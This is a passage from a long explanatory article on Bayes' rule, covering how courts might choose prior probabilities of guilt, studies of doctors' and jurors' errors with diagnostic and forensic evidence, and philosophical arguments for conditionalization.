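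They also argue against adding up probabilities from different trials. If either X or Y must have committed a crime in a locked room, the law still presumes X innocent at X's trial and Y innocent at Y's. Combining the two presumptions would lead to the absurd conclusion that neither did it. This argument explains how the law can make both presumptions, but it does not make the 95.3 per cent accurate. If courts using the fixed prior separately tried all 8,500 people who have the partial DNA profile, with no other evidence, they would convict all of them, and at least 8,499 would be innocent.

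### A comparison in a simulated town

Nobody can test these priors on real trials without knowing who was guilty, so Van Leeuwen and colleagues wrote a computer simulation in which 200 people walk among eight shops with security cameras. One person steals another's wallet. The thief may get caught in the act, and may later drop the wallet, which someone else can then pick up.

The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times, with three suspects each time: the thief, the innocent agent closest to the theft, and a randomly chosen innocent agent. They used up to three findings about each suspect:

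| Finding | Thief | Innocent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Caught in the act | 1.3% | 0% |
| Holding the wallet at the end | 29.1% | 2.0% |
| On camera at the scene | 90.5% | 5.8% |

They then calculated the probability of guilt with each prior and counted how often it passed 0.95. The opportunity prior depended on where the agents had been in each run.

| Suspect | Opportunity prior | Fixed prior of 1 in 100 |
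|---|---|---|
| Thief | 489 of 1,000 | 13 of 1,000 |
| Closest innocent agent | 2 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Random innocent agent | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

A population prior of 1 in 200 gave results similar to those of the fixed prior.

The opportunity prior led to far more thieves being identified, but also to two false convictions. Every conviction, correct or false, came from a run with no more than two people at the scene and fewer than 25 who could have been there. The innocent agents had been close to the theft, and the other evidence happened to count against them.

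The fixed prior did badly mainly because the evidence was weak. Having the wallet and appearing on camera at the scene raise a prior of 1 in 100 only to about 70 per cent, so the only thieves to pass 95 per cent were those caught in the act. If one person was at the scene and 20 could have been there, the opportunity prior is 5 per cent, and the same two findings raise it to about 95 per cent. If the simulation had included stronger evidence, such as DNA, more thieves would have been convicted under the fixed prior.

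The opportunity prior also benefited from the researchers knowing where every agent had been. A court would have to estimate where people had been, and counting too few people would increase the risk of a false conviction. The results are weak evidence about Lindley's prior for a whole country, since 1 in 200 is 85,000 times as high as 1 in 17 million.

### Is the presumption of innocence a probability?

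The philosopher Larry Laudan, in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior* (2013), argues that the presumption of innocence asks jurors to accept only that they have not yet seen proof of guilt, which is true when the trial begins. Asking them to believe that the defendant did not commit the crime would be asking for a belief without evidence, and people may not be able to believe things on request.

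The jury's verdict does not require that belief either, since an acquittal means only that the prosecution has not proved guilt. Laudan also cites a model instruction under which American jurors must presume innocence throughout their deliberations until they are satisfied that the government has proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. If the presumption were a low probability of guilt, jurors would have to keep that probability low as the evidence mounted, then suddenly raise it to near certainty. If the presumption is instead about whether guilt has been proved, they can raise the probability gradually while still presuming innocence.

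On this view, respecting the presumption of innocence does not require a prior of zero. But a court that uses Bayes' rule still needs some prior, and Laudan does not supply one. He takes the presumption to mean that jurors should ignore the fact that the defendant is on trial. He says this may or may not be reasonable, since American courts convict about 80 per cent of the people they try and most of those defendants are guilty.

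Meester and Stevens also see no conflict between a prior and the presumption of innocence, but Dahlman and Kolflaath argue that the two are related. They point out that a judge who starts from 1 in 17 million knows that the culprit could be foreign. In their view, the only reason to choose such a figure is to protect the defendant, so the judge is already applying a legal norm.

### Subjective priors

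In *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole*, the legal philosopher Anne Ruth Mackor compares a criminal case with a weather forecast. Anyone can look up how often it rains in the Netherlands and use that as a prior for rain. In criminal cases, reliable statistics are often lacking, so the prior has to be a subjective estimate. Mackor suggests that judges vary this estimate within a reasonable range to see what difference it makes.

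*In Defence of Subjectivity* (Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, 2026) denies that a lack of statistics is a special problem. Following de Finetti, it treats every probability as a degree of belief, so there is no "true" prior for a judge to find. Frequencies are useful, but somebody has to decide whether they apply. For example, if local residents commit 80 per cent of the burglaries in a district, the judge must still consider whether that figure is relevant to a suspect arrested at a railway station.

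Bozza and colleagues suggest putting a number on a belief by comparing it with drawing a ball from an urn. A judge who thinks a proposition is as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn of 10 red and 90 white balls gives it a probability of 10 per cent. In their example, police find a burglary suspect 500 metres from the scene, and he has no alibi. Before considering the DNA, the judge might put the probability that he left the trace at 1 in 100. If the police had found him only by searching a national database, the prior would be much lower. Lawyers can challenge the judge's prior only if the judge states it.

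Stating priors openly does not, however, resolve disagreement about them. If one judge's prior is 1 in 100 and another's is 1 in 10,000, a likelihood ratio of 2,000 gives probabilities of 95 and 17 per cent. Both judges can be coherent, and de Finetti's theory does not determine which of them is right, although the facts of the case may make one prior much easier to defend.

Hampson uses no numbers. Judges using her checklist state which explanation seems more probable before they consider the evidence, and why. This might have helped in the Swedish bathtub case, where the mistake was apparently to overlook how common suicide is. It would help less when murder is clearly less probable beforehand and the question is whether the evidence is strong enough to make up for that.

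### A prior from the costs of wrong verdicts

Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, wants a prior that does not vary from judge to judge. He starts from the harm of a wrong verdict and reasons in the same way as for the treatment threshold in medicine. Let a wrongful acquittal have a cost of 1 and a wrongful conviction a cost of s, and let correct verdicts cost nothing. If p is the probability of guilt, convicting has the lower expected cost when

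p > s / (s + 1)

Günther then sets the prior at 1 minus this threshold, which is 1 / (s + 1). The more serious a wrongful conviction would be, the higher the threshold and the lower the prior. Dividing the odds at the threshold, s to 1, by the prior odds, 1 to s, gives the likelihood ratio that the evidence must exceed:

Required likelihood ratio = s / (1/s) = s²

If a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for convicting is a 0.9 probability of guilt, the prior is 0.1, and a conviction requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 81.

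To show how s might depend on the crime, Günther counts every three years in prison as one unit. The maximum Dutch fixed-term sentence for murder is 30 years, so s is 10. For shoplifting, the maximum of four years and a fine gives an s of about 1.35:

| Charge | s | Threshold | Prior | Required likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 100 |
| Shoplifting | 1.35 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.8 |

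Günther presents these as illustrations and leaves the right scale for later research. On the illustrative scale, a court could convict someone of shoplifting on evidence less than twice as probable if they were guilty as if they were innocent. A different scale could avoid that result, but would not explain why the prior should depend on the punishment. The harm of a wrongful conviction is a reason to require a high probability of guilt before convicting, but it does not make the defendant less likely to have committed the crime. In a comment on Laudan's post, a Bayesian reader recommends letting this harm affect only the threshold for conviction, not the probability of guilt.

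Günther objects to priors taken from real frequencies because they depend on the reference class. Even an ideal reference class might give a prior above the threshold for conviction, and a court could then convict without any evidence. He also shows that a small difference in the prior can change the verdict. If the probability of the evidence is 0.7 given guilt and 0.1 overall, a prior of 0.13 gives a posterior of 0.91, which is above a threshold of 0.9, but a prior of 0.12 gives only 0.84.

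This example exaggerates the effect because the overall probability of the evidence depends on the prior. If the likelihoods stay the same, lowering the prior from 0.13 to 0.12 reduces the posterior only to 0.902, which is still above the threshold. The judge would acquit with a prior of 0.115, so a small difference in the prior can still change the verdict in a close case.

### When does the choice of prior matter?

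The proposals differ enormously in how much evidence they would require for a 95 per cent probability of guilt:

| Basis of the prior | Prior | Required likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch conviction rate | 0.90 | 2.1 |
| Even odds | 0.50 | 19 |
| Günther, with a threshold of 0.95 | 0.05 | 361 |
| Dahlman's fixed prior | 0.01 | 1,881 |
| Opportunity, 200 people | 0.005 | 3,781 |
| Population of the Netherlands | 1 in 17 million | 323 million |
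| Population of the world | 1 in 8 billion | 152 billion |

A court may not need to choose between them. In a sensitivity analysis, one repeats the calculation with different priors to see whether the conclusion changes. The American paternity case *State v. Boyd* is an example. The likelihood ratio was 1,121 in favour of the accused man being the father. With a prior of 0.01, the calculation is

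Posterior odds = (0.01 / 0.99) × 1,121 = 11.3

which is a probability of about 0.92. One can also work backwards to find the lowest prior that gives a probability of 0.9:

Lowest prior = 9 / (9 + 1,121) = 0.008

Any prior above about 0.008 therefore gives a posterior probability of paternity above 0.9. A lower prior would mean treating the accused as one of more than 125 equally likely men. Few people would choose such a low prior if the mother had had a relationship with him, so people could disagree widely about the prior and still agree that he was probably the father.

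With weaker evidence, the prior decides the answer. Suppose the likelihood ratio were 10:

| Prior | Posterior with a ratio of 1,121 | Posterior with a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.91 |

For priors between 0.01 and 0.5, the stronger evidence always gives a probability above 0.9, while the weaker evidence gives anything from 0.09 to 0.91. A ratio of 10 gives a probability above 0.9 only if the prior is at least 0.47, so it would convince almost no one except those who already thought the man was as likely as not to be the father.

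Bozza and colleagues say that strong evidence can "wash out" the prior, so that the conclusion is the same whether the prior odds are 1 to 2, 1 to 1,000 or 1 to a million. To reach a probability of 95 per cent from even the lowest of these priors, the likelihood ratio would have to be at least 19 million. The much lower ratio in *Boyd* would give probabilities of 99.8, 53 and 0.1 per cent from the three priors. A DNA profile may be rare enough to support a ratio of 19 million, but the risk of laboratory error can keep the ratio far lower.

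If reasonable priors lead to different conclusions, the court needs a rule for deciding the case. *Reasonable doubt and reasonable priors* suggests acquitting if any reasonable prior leaves enough doubt, even a prior that the judge or juror does not share. The presumption of innocence would then affect how the court uses the range of priors, without requiring a particular one. In *Boyd*, if 0.01 was a reasonable prior, the evidence would meet a standard of 0.9 but not one of 0.95. Somebody would still have to decide which priors are reasonable, since allowing a prior of 1 in 8 billion would rule out almost every conviction.

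A sensitivity analysis can also vary the likelihoods. For the Simonshaven murder, Fenton and colleagues varied the main subjective probabilities in their network over the range that the prosecution or defence might consider reasonable. The probability that the husband was guilty stayed high but was generally below 95 per cent. Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, objects that this tests only small changes to one network. Dahlman had built a very different network for the same case, and Meester expects that any two teams working separately would also build very different networks. A conclusion that holds for every reasonable prior in one network could therefore change if somebody drew the network differently.

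## How well do doctors, jurors and judges apply the rule?

Doctors and jurors seldom use Bayes' rule to calculate how far a finding should change their minds. They judge this informally, and psychologists have compared such judgements with the rule since the 1960s. According to *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995), the first experimenters concluded that people revise probabilities in the right direction but not far enough. In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people do not reason by the rule at all, and other psychologists found that people often neglect the prior. In later experiments, doctors mostly overestimated what a positive test meant, and mock jurors mostly underestimated what a match meant.

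### A question for Harvard doctors

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked 60 medical students and doctors at Harvard a question about a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people and a test for it with a false positive rate of 5 per cent. If someone tests positive and you know nothing about their symptoms, how likely are they to have the disease? CardioExchange's *“Numbers Traps” in Clinical Practice* (2011) reports that 11 of the 60 gave the correct answer of 2 per cent, while 27 answered 95 per cent.

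Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 others test positive, so no more than one in 51 people with a positive result has it. Those who answered 95 per cent had probably subtracted the false positive rate from 100, again transposing the conditional. The question omits the test's sensitivity, but a less sensitive test would only lower the correct answer.

Other researchers repeated the question in 2014 with 61 people at one hospital, and 14 got it right. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that the senior doctors did about as well as everyone else, with 6 correct out of 25. The question left out the test's sensitivity, but this does not explain the mistake. When Morgan and colleagues gave 553 primary care practitioners in the United States a version that stated a sensitivity of 100 per cent, the median answer was still 95 per cent.

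The mammography exercise comes from *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (Eddy, 1982). About 95 of 100 doctors put the probability of cancer after a positive mammogram at around 75 per cent, when it is just under 8 per cent. Eddy described these doctors as an informal group, so the result does not reliably measure how common the mistake is.

Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015), in *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, reviewed 22 studies in which health professionals had to combine a prior with a test's accuracy. Thirteen gave the share of correct answers, which ranged from 0 to 61 per cent. Most participants overestimated the probability of disease after a positive result. In one study, 56 per cent of participants gave a higher probability of disease after a negative result than before it. Experience did not reliably help, and in one study newly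 qualified doctors did better than experienced ones, with 29 per cent correct compared with 15 per cent.

### Counts in place of percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suspected that the percentages caused much of the difficulty. They gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems, including the mammography exercise, in two forms, one with percentages and the other with counts such as "10 out of every 1,000 women". None of the students knew Bayes' rule. The researchers accepted an answer only if the number was right and the student's notes showed a correct method, though they overlooked slips in the final division.

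When the problems used percentages, 69 of the 433 answers (16 per cent) were correct, compared with 46 per cent when they used counts. The students' notes showed how they went wrong. In 67 of the answers to the percentage problems, students gave the sensitivity as the posterior probability. In another 39 they multiplied the prior by the sensitivity and stopped there, and in 30 they subtracted the false positive rate from the sensitivity.

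Counts make the calculation easier because they already include the prior, so people don't have to account separately for how rare cancer is. Describing a group in percentages does not give the same benefit. In a second study, 15 students answered some problems about the probability for one person and others about the percentage of a group. They got 66 of 540 answers right on the single-person problems and 60 of 540 on the group problems.

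The improvement can be even larger. Cosmides and Tooby (1996), in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, rewrote the Harvard question using counts. According to CardioExchange, 3 of 25 Stanford students answered the original correctly, and 19 of 25 answered the new version correctly. But the new version also stated that everybody with the disease tests positive, so some of the improvement may have come from a clearer question.

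Counts help doctors as well. In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), doctors reached the correct answer 46 per cent of the time when given counts. In the review by Whiting and colleagues, all five studies of the question found that counts improved health professionals' estimates.

### A stain that favours the rarer tumour

Pathologists often stain a tissue sample with an antibody to help decide between two kinds of tumour. Galloway (2011), in *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry*, asked British pathologists about an invented case. After looking at the tissue, an experienced colleague thinks there is a 99 per cent chance of tumour A and a 1 per cent chance of tumour B. An antibody stains 80 per cent of B tumours and 10 per cent of A tumours, and it stains this one. The probability of tumour B is then

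P(B | stain) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.008 / 0.107 = 0.075

Out of 1,000 similar patients, 990 have tumour A and 10 have tumour B. The stain is taken up by 99 of the A tumours and 8 of the B tumours. Although a B tumour is eight times as likely to take the stain, a patient whose tumour takes it is still far more likely to have tumour A.

The 43 consultants who answered gave probabilities from 0 to 100 per cent. The median answer was 10 per cent, close to the correct figure, but the mean was 29.7 per cent because a cluster of consultants answered 90 per cent or more. Thirty-eight per cent gave at least double the correct figure, and 33 per cent gave half of it or less. Any pathologist who answered below 1 per cent took a stain typical of tumour B as evidence against tumour B.

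Trainees, other doctors and medical students also had a median of 10 per cent. This may overstate how well they reasoned, since 10 per cent is also the share of A tumours that take the stain, and some people may just have repeated that number. The sample was small, and almost half the consultants in the wider survey skipped this question. But two pathologists seeing the same slide and stain could evidently reach opposite diagnoses.

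### Is the prior wrong, or the updating?

In these exercises the researcher supplies the prior, but in practice a doctor has to estimate it and may get it wrong before any test. Morgan and colleagues described patients to their 553 practitioners and asked for the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. They compared the answers with figures from published research. The last column of the table is a further calculation that applies the published likelihood ratio to the practitioners' own median prior.

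| Disease and test | Prior: practitioners | Prior: research | After a positive result: practitioners | After a positive result: research | Correct posterior for the practitioners' prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% | 91% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% | 41–63% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% | 18–23% |
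| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% | 69% |

For the mammogram and the chest X-ray, the practitioners' final estimates were far too high mainly because their priors were too high. Given those priors, they updated about as much as they should have. But they updated far too much on a positive exercise test, treating its likelihood ratio of 2.0 to 2.7 as if it were about 21. They also tended to ignore negative mammograms, and their median estimate was 5 per cent both before and after the result. These estimates are medians for the whole group, so individuals may have made other mistakes.

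A doctor's probabilities may not be consistent with each other. Teaching material from the University of California, San Francisco describes a study in which doctors gave probabilities for several competing diagnoses, including heart disease and acid reflux. The estimates for heart disease ranged from 1 to 99 per cent. Most doctors' probabilities added up to much more than 100 per cent, although only one of the diagnoses was supposed to be true.

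In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024) asked 414 family doctors in Istanbul to estimate the probability of disease before and after a test. The doctors' median estimate for breast cancer was 10 per cent before a mammogram and 50 per cent after a positive one, compared with research-based figures of 0.2 and 8.7 per cent.

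Ataç and colleagues treat some doubtful figures as correct. They put the probability of COVID-19 at 45 to 56 per cent before a test and 0.04 per cent after a negative result, which would require a test that misses fewer than 1 infection in 2,000. The doctors' median estimate of 50 per cent after a negative result was probably too high, but by much less than the comparison with 0.04 per cent suggests.

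### Do better answers change decisions?

Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015), in *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, ran a randomised trial with 874 doctors, most of them in Britain. The doctors read about a woman with a 50 per cent probability of having an invented disease, "Green syndrome", who then tested positive. The test had a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, so the likelihood ratio was 6 and the correct posterior probability was 6/7, or 86 per cent.

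One group read only a short text. The others also got one of three graphics. The first was a nomogram, on which the doctor draws a straight line from the prior through the likelihood ratio to the posterior. The second was a plot of the posterior for every possible prior. The third was a tree of counts, in which 300 of 500 patients with the disease and 50 of 500 without it test positive.

| Presentation | Gave the correct probability | Would treat the patient |
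|---|---|---|
| Text only | 11.8% | 55.7% |
| Nomogram | 25.8% | 57.7% |
| Plot | 39.9% | 65.1% |
| Tree of counts | 35.3% | 64.3% |

The graphics helped, but even with the best of them, most doctors got the answer wrong. In the group with the tree, 84 per cent of doctors correctly picked out the 300 patients who had the disease and tested positive. Many of them must therefore have failed to divide 300 by 350.

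The plot and the tree also made doctors more willing to treat the patient, by about nine percentage points, although the tree's effect could be due to chance. This seems to have happened because doctors' probability estimates changed. Doctors who chose to treat estimated the probability at 81 per cent on average, compared with 54 per cent among those who did not. When the researchers adjusted for each doctor's estimate, the effect of the plot disappeared.

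Better answers therefore changed what doctors said they would do, though the new decisions may not have been better. The treatment could stop a serious disease from getting worse, but it was expensive and often had side effects. The researchers did not define a correct choice or follow real patients.

### Teaching the idea or showing examples

Other researchers have tried to teach the reasoning itself, because graphics help only when somebody supplies them. In *Effect of Teaching Bayesian Methods*, Brush, Lee and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned medical students to three groups, and 61 students finished. One group watched an 18-minute video about priors and likelihood ratios, which taught them to start from the prior and adjust it. Another worked through 27 written cases and learned the most likely diagnosis in each. A control group read briefly about the diseases. At least a day later,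 all three groups estimated probabilities before and after a test in new cases.

The researchers compared each student's revision with the one Bayes' rule gives from that student's own prior. The average difference was 0.4 percentage points after the video, 3.5 after the examples and 4.3 in the control group. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out, so these averages understate the errors in individual answers. In cases of a disease the lessons had not covered, the video group revised too far by 2.0 points, while the examples group revised too little by 4.6 points and the control group by 7.9.

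The video may explain only part of the benefit, because in the final test the researchers gave the tests' sensitivities, specificities and likelihood ratios only to the students who had watched it. The students given examples had received feedback only on the diagnosis, not on their probabilities, so the trial also provides little evidence about what practice with better feedback could do. It did not measure decisions or check whether the benefit lasted.

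### Mock jurors and a matching hair

Jurors face the same problem with a forensic match. *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Thompson and Schumann, 1987) reports an experiment in which 144 students read about a man in a ski mask who robbed a liquor store. The police arrested a suspect nearby and found the mask in a bin. The students' first estimates of the probability of guilt averaged 25 per cent. They then learned that a hair in the mask matched the suspect's.

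Half the students read that there was only a 2 per cent chance of a match if the suspect was innocent. The others read that 2 per cent of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. The information was the same, but the students responded differently:

| | "2 per cent chance if innocent" | "20,000 people in the city" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer consistent with the prosecutor's fallacy | 22% | 4% |
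| Answer consistent with the defence attorney's fallacy | 8% | 17% |
| Average final probability of guilt | 72% | 53% |

Counts helped the medical students and doctors, but here the number of matching people mostly moved the answers towards the defence. The counts in a medical problem include the prior, whereas the figure of 20,000 matching people doesn't show how likely each was to be the robber.

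The researchers counted an answer of exactly 98 per cent as the prosecutor's fallacy, and an estimate that did not change after the match as the defence attorney's fallacy. This method is rough, because a student who began at 50 per cent would be right to finish at 98 per cent.

Most students committed neither fallacy but still gave the match too little weight. Their average final estimate was 63 per cent, but applying Bayes' rule to each student's own prior gives an average of 93 per cent. That comparison assumes the hair examiner never makes a mistake. A student who started at 25 per cent and suspected examiners wrongly match one pair of hairs in five should have reached only 61 per cent, so some of the apparent caution may have been reasonable.

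In a second experiment, 73 students read about a murder in which a detective gave a neighbour a 10 per cent probability of guilt. The neighbour turned out to have the killer's blood type, which is found in only 1 per cent of people. This match should raise the probability to 92 per cent. The students read a prosecution argument and a defence argument, each based on one of the fallacies. Fifty thought the defence's argument was correct, 21 thought the prosecution's was, and only 16 rejected both.

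After reading the prosecution's argument, the students on average wanted the detective to raise the estimate to just 31 per cent, and after reading the defence's, to 24 per cent. Even the higher figure corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 4 for the match, rather than 100. Two thirds of the students said at least once that the detective should not change the estimate at all. The students read alone, whereas a real jury would hear witnesses and discuss the evidence.

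### Would a likelihood ratio be clearer?

Forensic scientists increasingly report a likelihood ratio instead of a random match probability. In *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, Thompson and Newman (2015) noted that it was still unclear which format lay people would find easiest, and tested random match probabilities, likelihood ratios and verbal equivalents on 541 members of the public.

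Medical studies give little reason to expect likelihood ratios to be easy to use. In one study in the review by Whiting and colleagues, 17 per cent of health professionals could define the likelihood ratio of a positive result, while 76 per cent could define sensitivity. Three studies found that giving likelihood ratios led to more accurate estimates than giving sensitivity and specificity, and three found the opposite. In the Green syndrome trial, doctors read a text that gave the ratio as 6. The prior odds were even, so they only had to convert odds of 6 to 1 into a probability, but just 30 of the 255 who had the text alone did so correctly. Jurors would usually have a harder task, because they would also have to choose the prior.

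There is less evidence about judges. The judgment that quashed Sally Clark's convictions contains a transposed conditional, so judges can make this mistake, but one example doesn't show how often they do. In *Investigating the value of qualitative Bayesian networks of complete cases*, Hampson and van Leeuwen each built a Bayesian network of a Dutch appeal court's verdict on a supermarket robbery. The conviction rested on many weak items of evidence, including camera footage, eyewitnesses and phone data. The networks revealed some unstated assumptions but no fallacy in the court's reasoning. But this was only one case, and a written verdict may not show mistakes the judges made while deciding.

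### Arithmetic or judgement?

Brush and colleagues object that the best-known puzzles are unlike ordinary diagnosis because their priors are so low that almost any positive result is probably false. They add that people may misunderstand the question. In their trial, even the untrained students revised their probabilities by nearly the right amount. The large effect of replacing percentages with counts also suggests that many wrong answers come from the form of the question. Doctors who cannot estimate the probability of a disease may still recognise who is more likely to have it. In the studies of pulmonary embolism described earlier, patients whose doctors thought an embolism the most likely diagnosis had one about three times as often as the others.

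An inaccurate probability also does not always lead to a bad decision. In the survey by Morgan and colleagues, 72.5 per cent of practitioners would give antibiotics for suspected pneumonia even after a negative X-ray, when the correct probability was 10 to 19 per cent. If the treatment threshold is 10 per cent, they were right to treat. It is harder to defend the 71 per cent who would give antibiotics to a man with bacteria in his urine but no pain or difficulty urinating, since his probability of infection was at most 8.3 per cent and could have been close to zero.

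Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026), in *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, asked 142 surgeons to choose between four ways of handling each of eight cases, with no arithmetic required. The researchers had ranked the options by how well they used the prior and the new evidence. The surgeons chose the fully Bayesian option 29 per cent of the time and the completely non-Bayesian one 9 per cent of the time. Most of the time they chose an option in between, which acknowledged the prior but gave it too little weight.

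How a surgeon reasoned in one case did not strongly predict how they reasoned in another. Parisien and colleagues suggest that experienced surgeons may sensibly adapt their approach to the situation, but they do not think this explains every answer. After a positive scan in a case about the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, only 11 per cent gave enough weight to the low prior probability of a fracture. Other surgeons might do worse, because those in the study were mostly experienced academics and the wording of the Bayesian options may have made them look like the preferred answers.

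The objection about low priors is weakest in screening, where low priors are normal. The family doctors in Istanbul screen women for cervical cancer as part of their work. Their median estimate of the probability of cancer after a positive smear test was 50 per cent, while the figure Ataç and colleagues took from the research was 0.14 per cent.

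## Why this rule and not another?

Psychologists who test doctors and jurors count an answer as wrong if it departs from Bayes' rule. This is fair only if people ought to follow the rule, and the proof of the theorem does not show that they should. The theorem relates probabilities that somebody holds at one time. A rule for how people should change their beliefs when they learn something is a norm and needs its own justification, as *Varieties of Legal Probabilism* (Stefaniak and Urbaniak, 2018) points out.

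### What the theorem leaves open

Before her test, the woman in the mammography exercise has a 0.01 probability of cancer, a 0.103 probability of a positive result and a 0.078 probability of cancer given a positive result. The theorem relates these numbers. If she put the probability of cancer given a positive result at 0.80, her probability of having cancer and testing positive would be 0.103 × 0.80, or 0.082, which is impossible because it is higher than her 0.01 probability of having cancer.

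Now she tests positive, and her probability of a positive result rises to 1. From then on, the theorem allows her any probability of cancer, including 0.80, as long as it fits her other new beliefs. To exclude 0.80, she needs a rule that connects her new beliefs with her old ones. Philosophers call this rule conditionalization. Somebody who learns E, and nothing else, should adopt the old conditional probability as the new belief:

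New P(H) = old P(H | E)

### The betting argument

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability with an argument about betting. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.51 to rain and 0.51 to no rain, and will pay 51p for a bet on either that returns £1 if it wins. A bookmaker can sell this person both bets for £1.02, but only one will pay out, so the person loses 2p whether or not it rains. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Doctors whose probabilities for mutually exclusive diagnoses add up to more than 100 per cent could be made to lose money in the same way.

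The philosopher David Lewis extended the argument to changes of belief, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973. Suppose the woman's probability of cancer given a positive result is 0.078, but she plans to believe 0.80 if she tests positive. The method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* then gives these bets:

- **Bet on the result.** Before the test, the bookmaker sells her a bet that pays £72.20 if the result is positive. She gives this a probability of 0.103, so she pays £7.44.
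- **Conditional bet on cancer.** Also before the test, he buys from her a bet that pays him £100 if she has cancer. He pays £7.80, and they cancel the bet if the result is negative.
- **Later bet on cancer.** If the result is positive, he sells her a bet that pays £100 if she has cancer. She now believes 0.80, so she pays £80.

Each price is fair by her own beliefs at the time, but she loses whatever happens:

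| | Negative | Positive, cancer | Positive, no cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the result | −£7.44 | +£64.76 | +£64.76 |
| Conditional bet on cancer | £0 | −£92.20 | +£7.80 |
| Later bet on cancer | Not made | +£20.00 | −£80.00 |
| Total | −£7.44 | −£7.44 | −£7.44 |

After a positive result, she has sold a bet for £7.80 and bought it back for £80. Her bet on the result refunds the £72.20 difference, but she paid £7.44 for that bet, so she loses £7.44 overall. Her guaranteed loss per £1 of stake is the probability of the evidence times the gap between the two beliefs, or 0.103 × 0.722 = 0.074. If she planned to adopt a probability below 0.078, the bookmaker would reverse the bets. Brian Skyrms proved that no such strategy works against someone who plans to conditionalize.

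The loss matters mainly as a sign of inconsistency, since she puts two prices on the same bet in the same circumstances. This is the reply to the objections that she could refuse to bet, or that a generous bookmaker could take the other side of each bet and guarantee her a profit. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised a more serious objection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the bookmaker has to know her plan in advance to choose the bets. If she has no plan and just finds herself believing 0.80 after the test, he cannot guarantee a profit. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* also accepts that choosing a new belief after the evidence arrives, by whatever method, does not lead to a sure loss. The argument therefore shows that people should not plan to break the rule, but not that they must always follow it.

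*An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (Pettigrew and Briggs, 2018) describes a related proof, by Peter Brown, that does not involve a bookmaker. It shows that, judged by a person's present probabilities, planning to conditionalize leads to decisions at least as good on average as any other plan. Suppose a treatment helps a patient with cancer nine times as much as it harms a patient without cancer, so treatment is worthwhile above a 10 per cent probability of cancer. Of 1,000 women, 103 test positive, and 8 of those have cancer. A doctor who then put the probability of cancer at 0.80 would treat all 103, producing 8 × 9 = 72 units of benefit and 95 units of harm. A doctor who put it at 0.078 would treat none of them without further tests, avoiding a net harm of 23 units.

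### The accuracy argument

Beliefs can also be good or bad apart from the decisions they lead to, because some are closer to the truth than others. One way to measure this is a squared-error score, also called the Brier score. If the woman's degree of belief that she has cancer is q, her penalty is (1 − q)² if she has it and q² if she does not. Let p be her present probability of cancer given a positive result. The penalty she should expect after a positive result is then

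p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, so the expected penalty is lowest when q equals p. Planning to believe 0.078 gives an expected penalty of 0.07, while planning to believe 0.80 gives 0.59.

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved a general version of this result. It holds for any "strictly proper" score, meaning one by which anyone with coherent probabilities expects them to be more accurate than any alternative. Plain distance from the truth is not strictly proper. If that were the penalty, the woman would minimise it by planning to be certain that she did not have cancer. Among the 103 women with positive results, a probability of 0 would give a total penalty of 8, and a probability of 0.078 would give about 15. The argument therefore depends on choosing a strictly proper score.

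It also depends on judging the plan by the woman's old probabilities. If she does have cancer, a belief of 0.80 would have been more accurate than 0.078. Pettigrew and Briggs therefore looked for an argument that holds whatever the truth is. They add the penalty for a person's beliefs before the evidence to the penalty for their beliefs afterwards. If the person does not plan to conditionalize, some other combination of beliefs and plan always has a lower total penalty in every possible case.

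The woman's case shows how this works, even if we score only three of her beliefs:

| | Her combination | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a positive result | 0.103 | 0.080 |
| Probability of cancer and a positive result | 0.008 | 0.056 |
| Planned belief in cancer after a positive result | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Penalty if negative | 0.0107 | 0.0095 |
| Penalty if positive, with cancer | 1.8287 | 1.8275 |
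| Penalty if positive, without cancer | 1.4447 | 1.3395 |

If the result is negative, for example, the penalty for her first two beliefs is 0.103² + 0.008², or 0.0107, and her planned belief adds no penalty. The alternative has a lower penalty in every row, and it follows Bayes' rule, since 0.056 / 0.080 is 0.70. But it implies that at least 5.6 per cent of women like her have cancer, when the true figure is 1 per cent. The argument shows that something is wrong with her combination of beliefs and plan, but not which part she should change.

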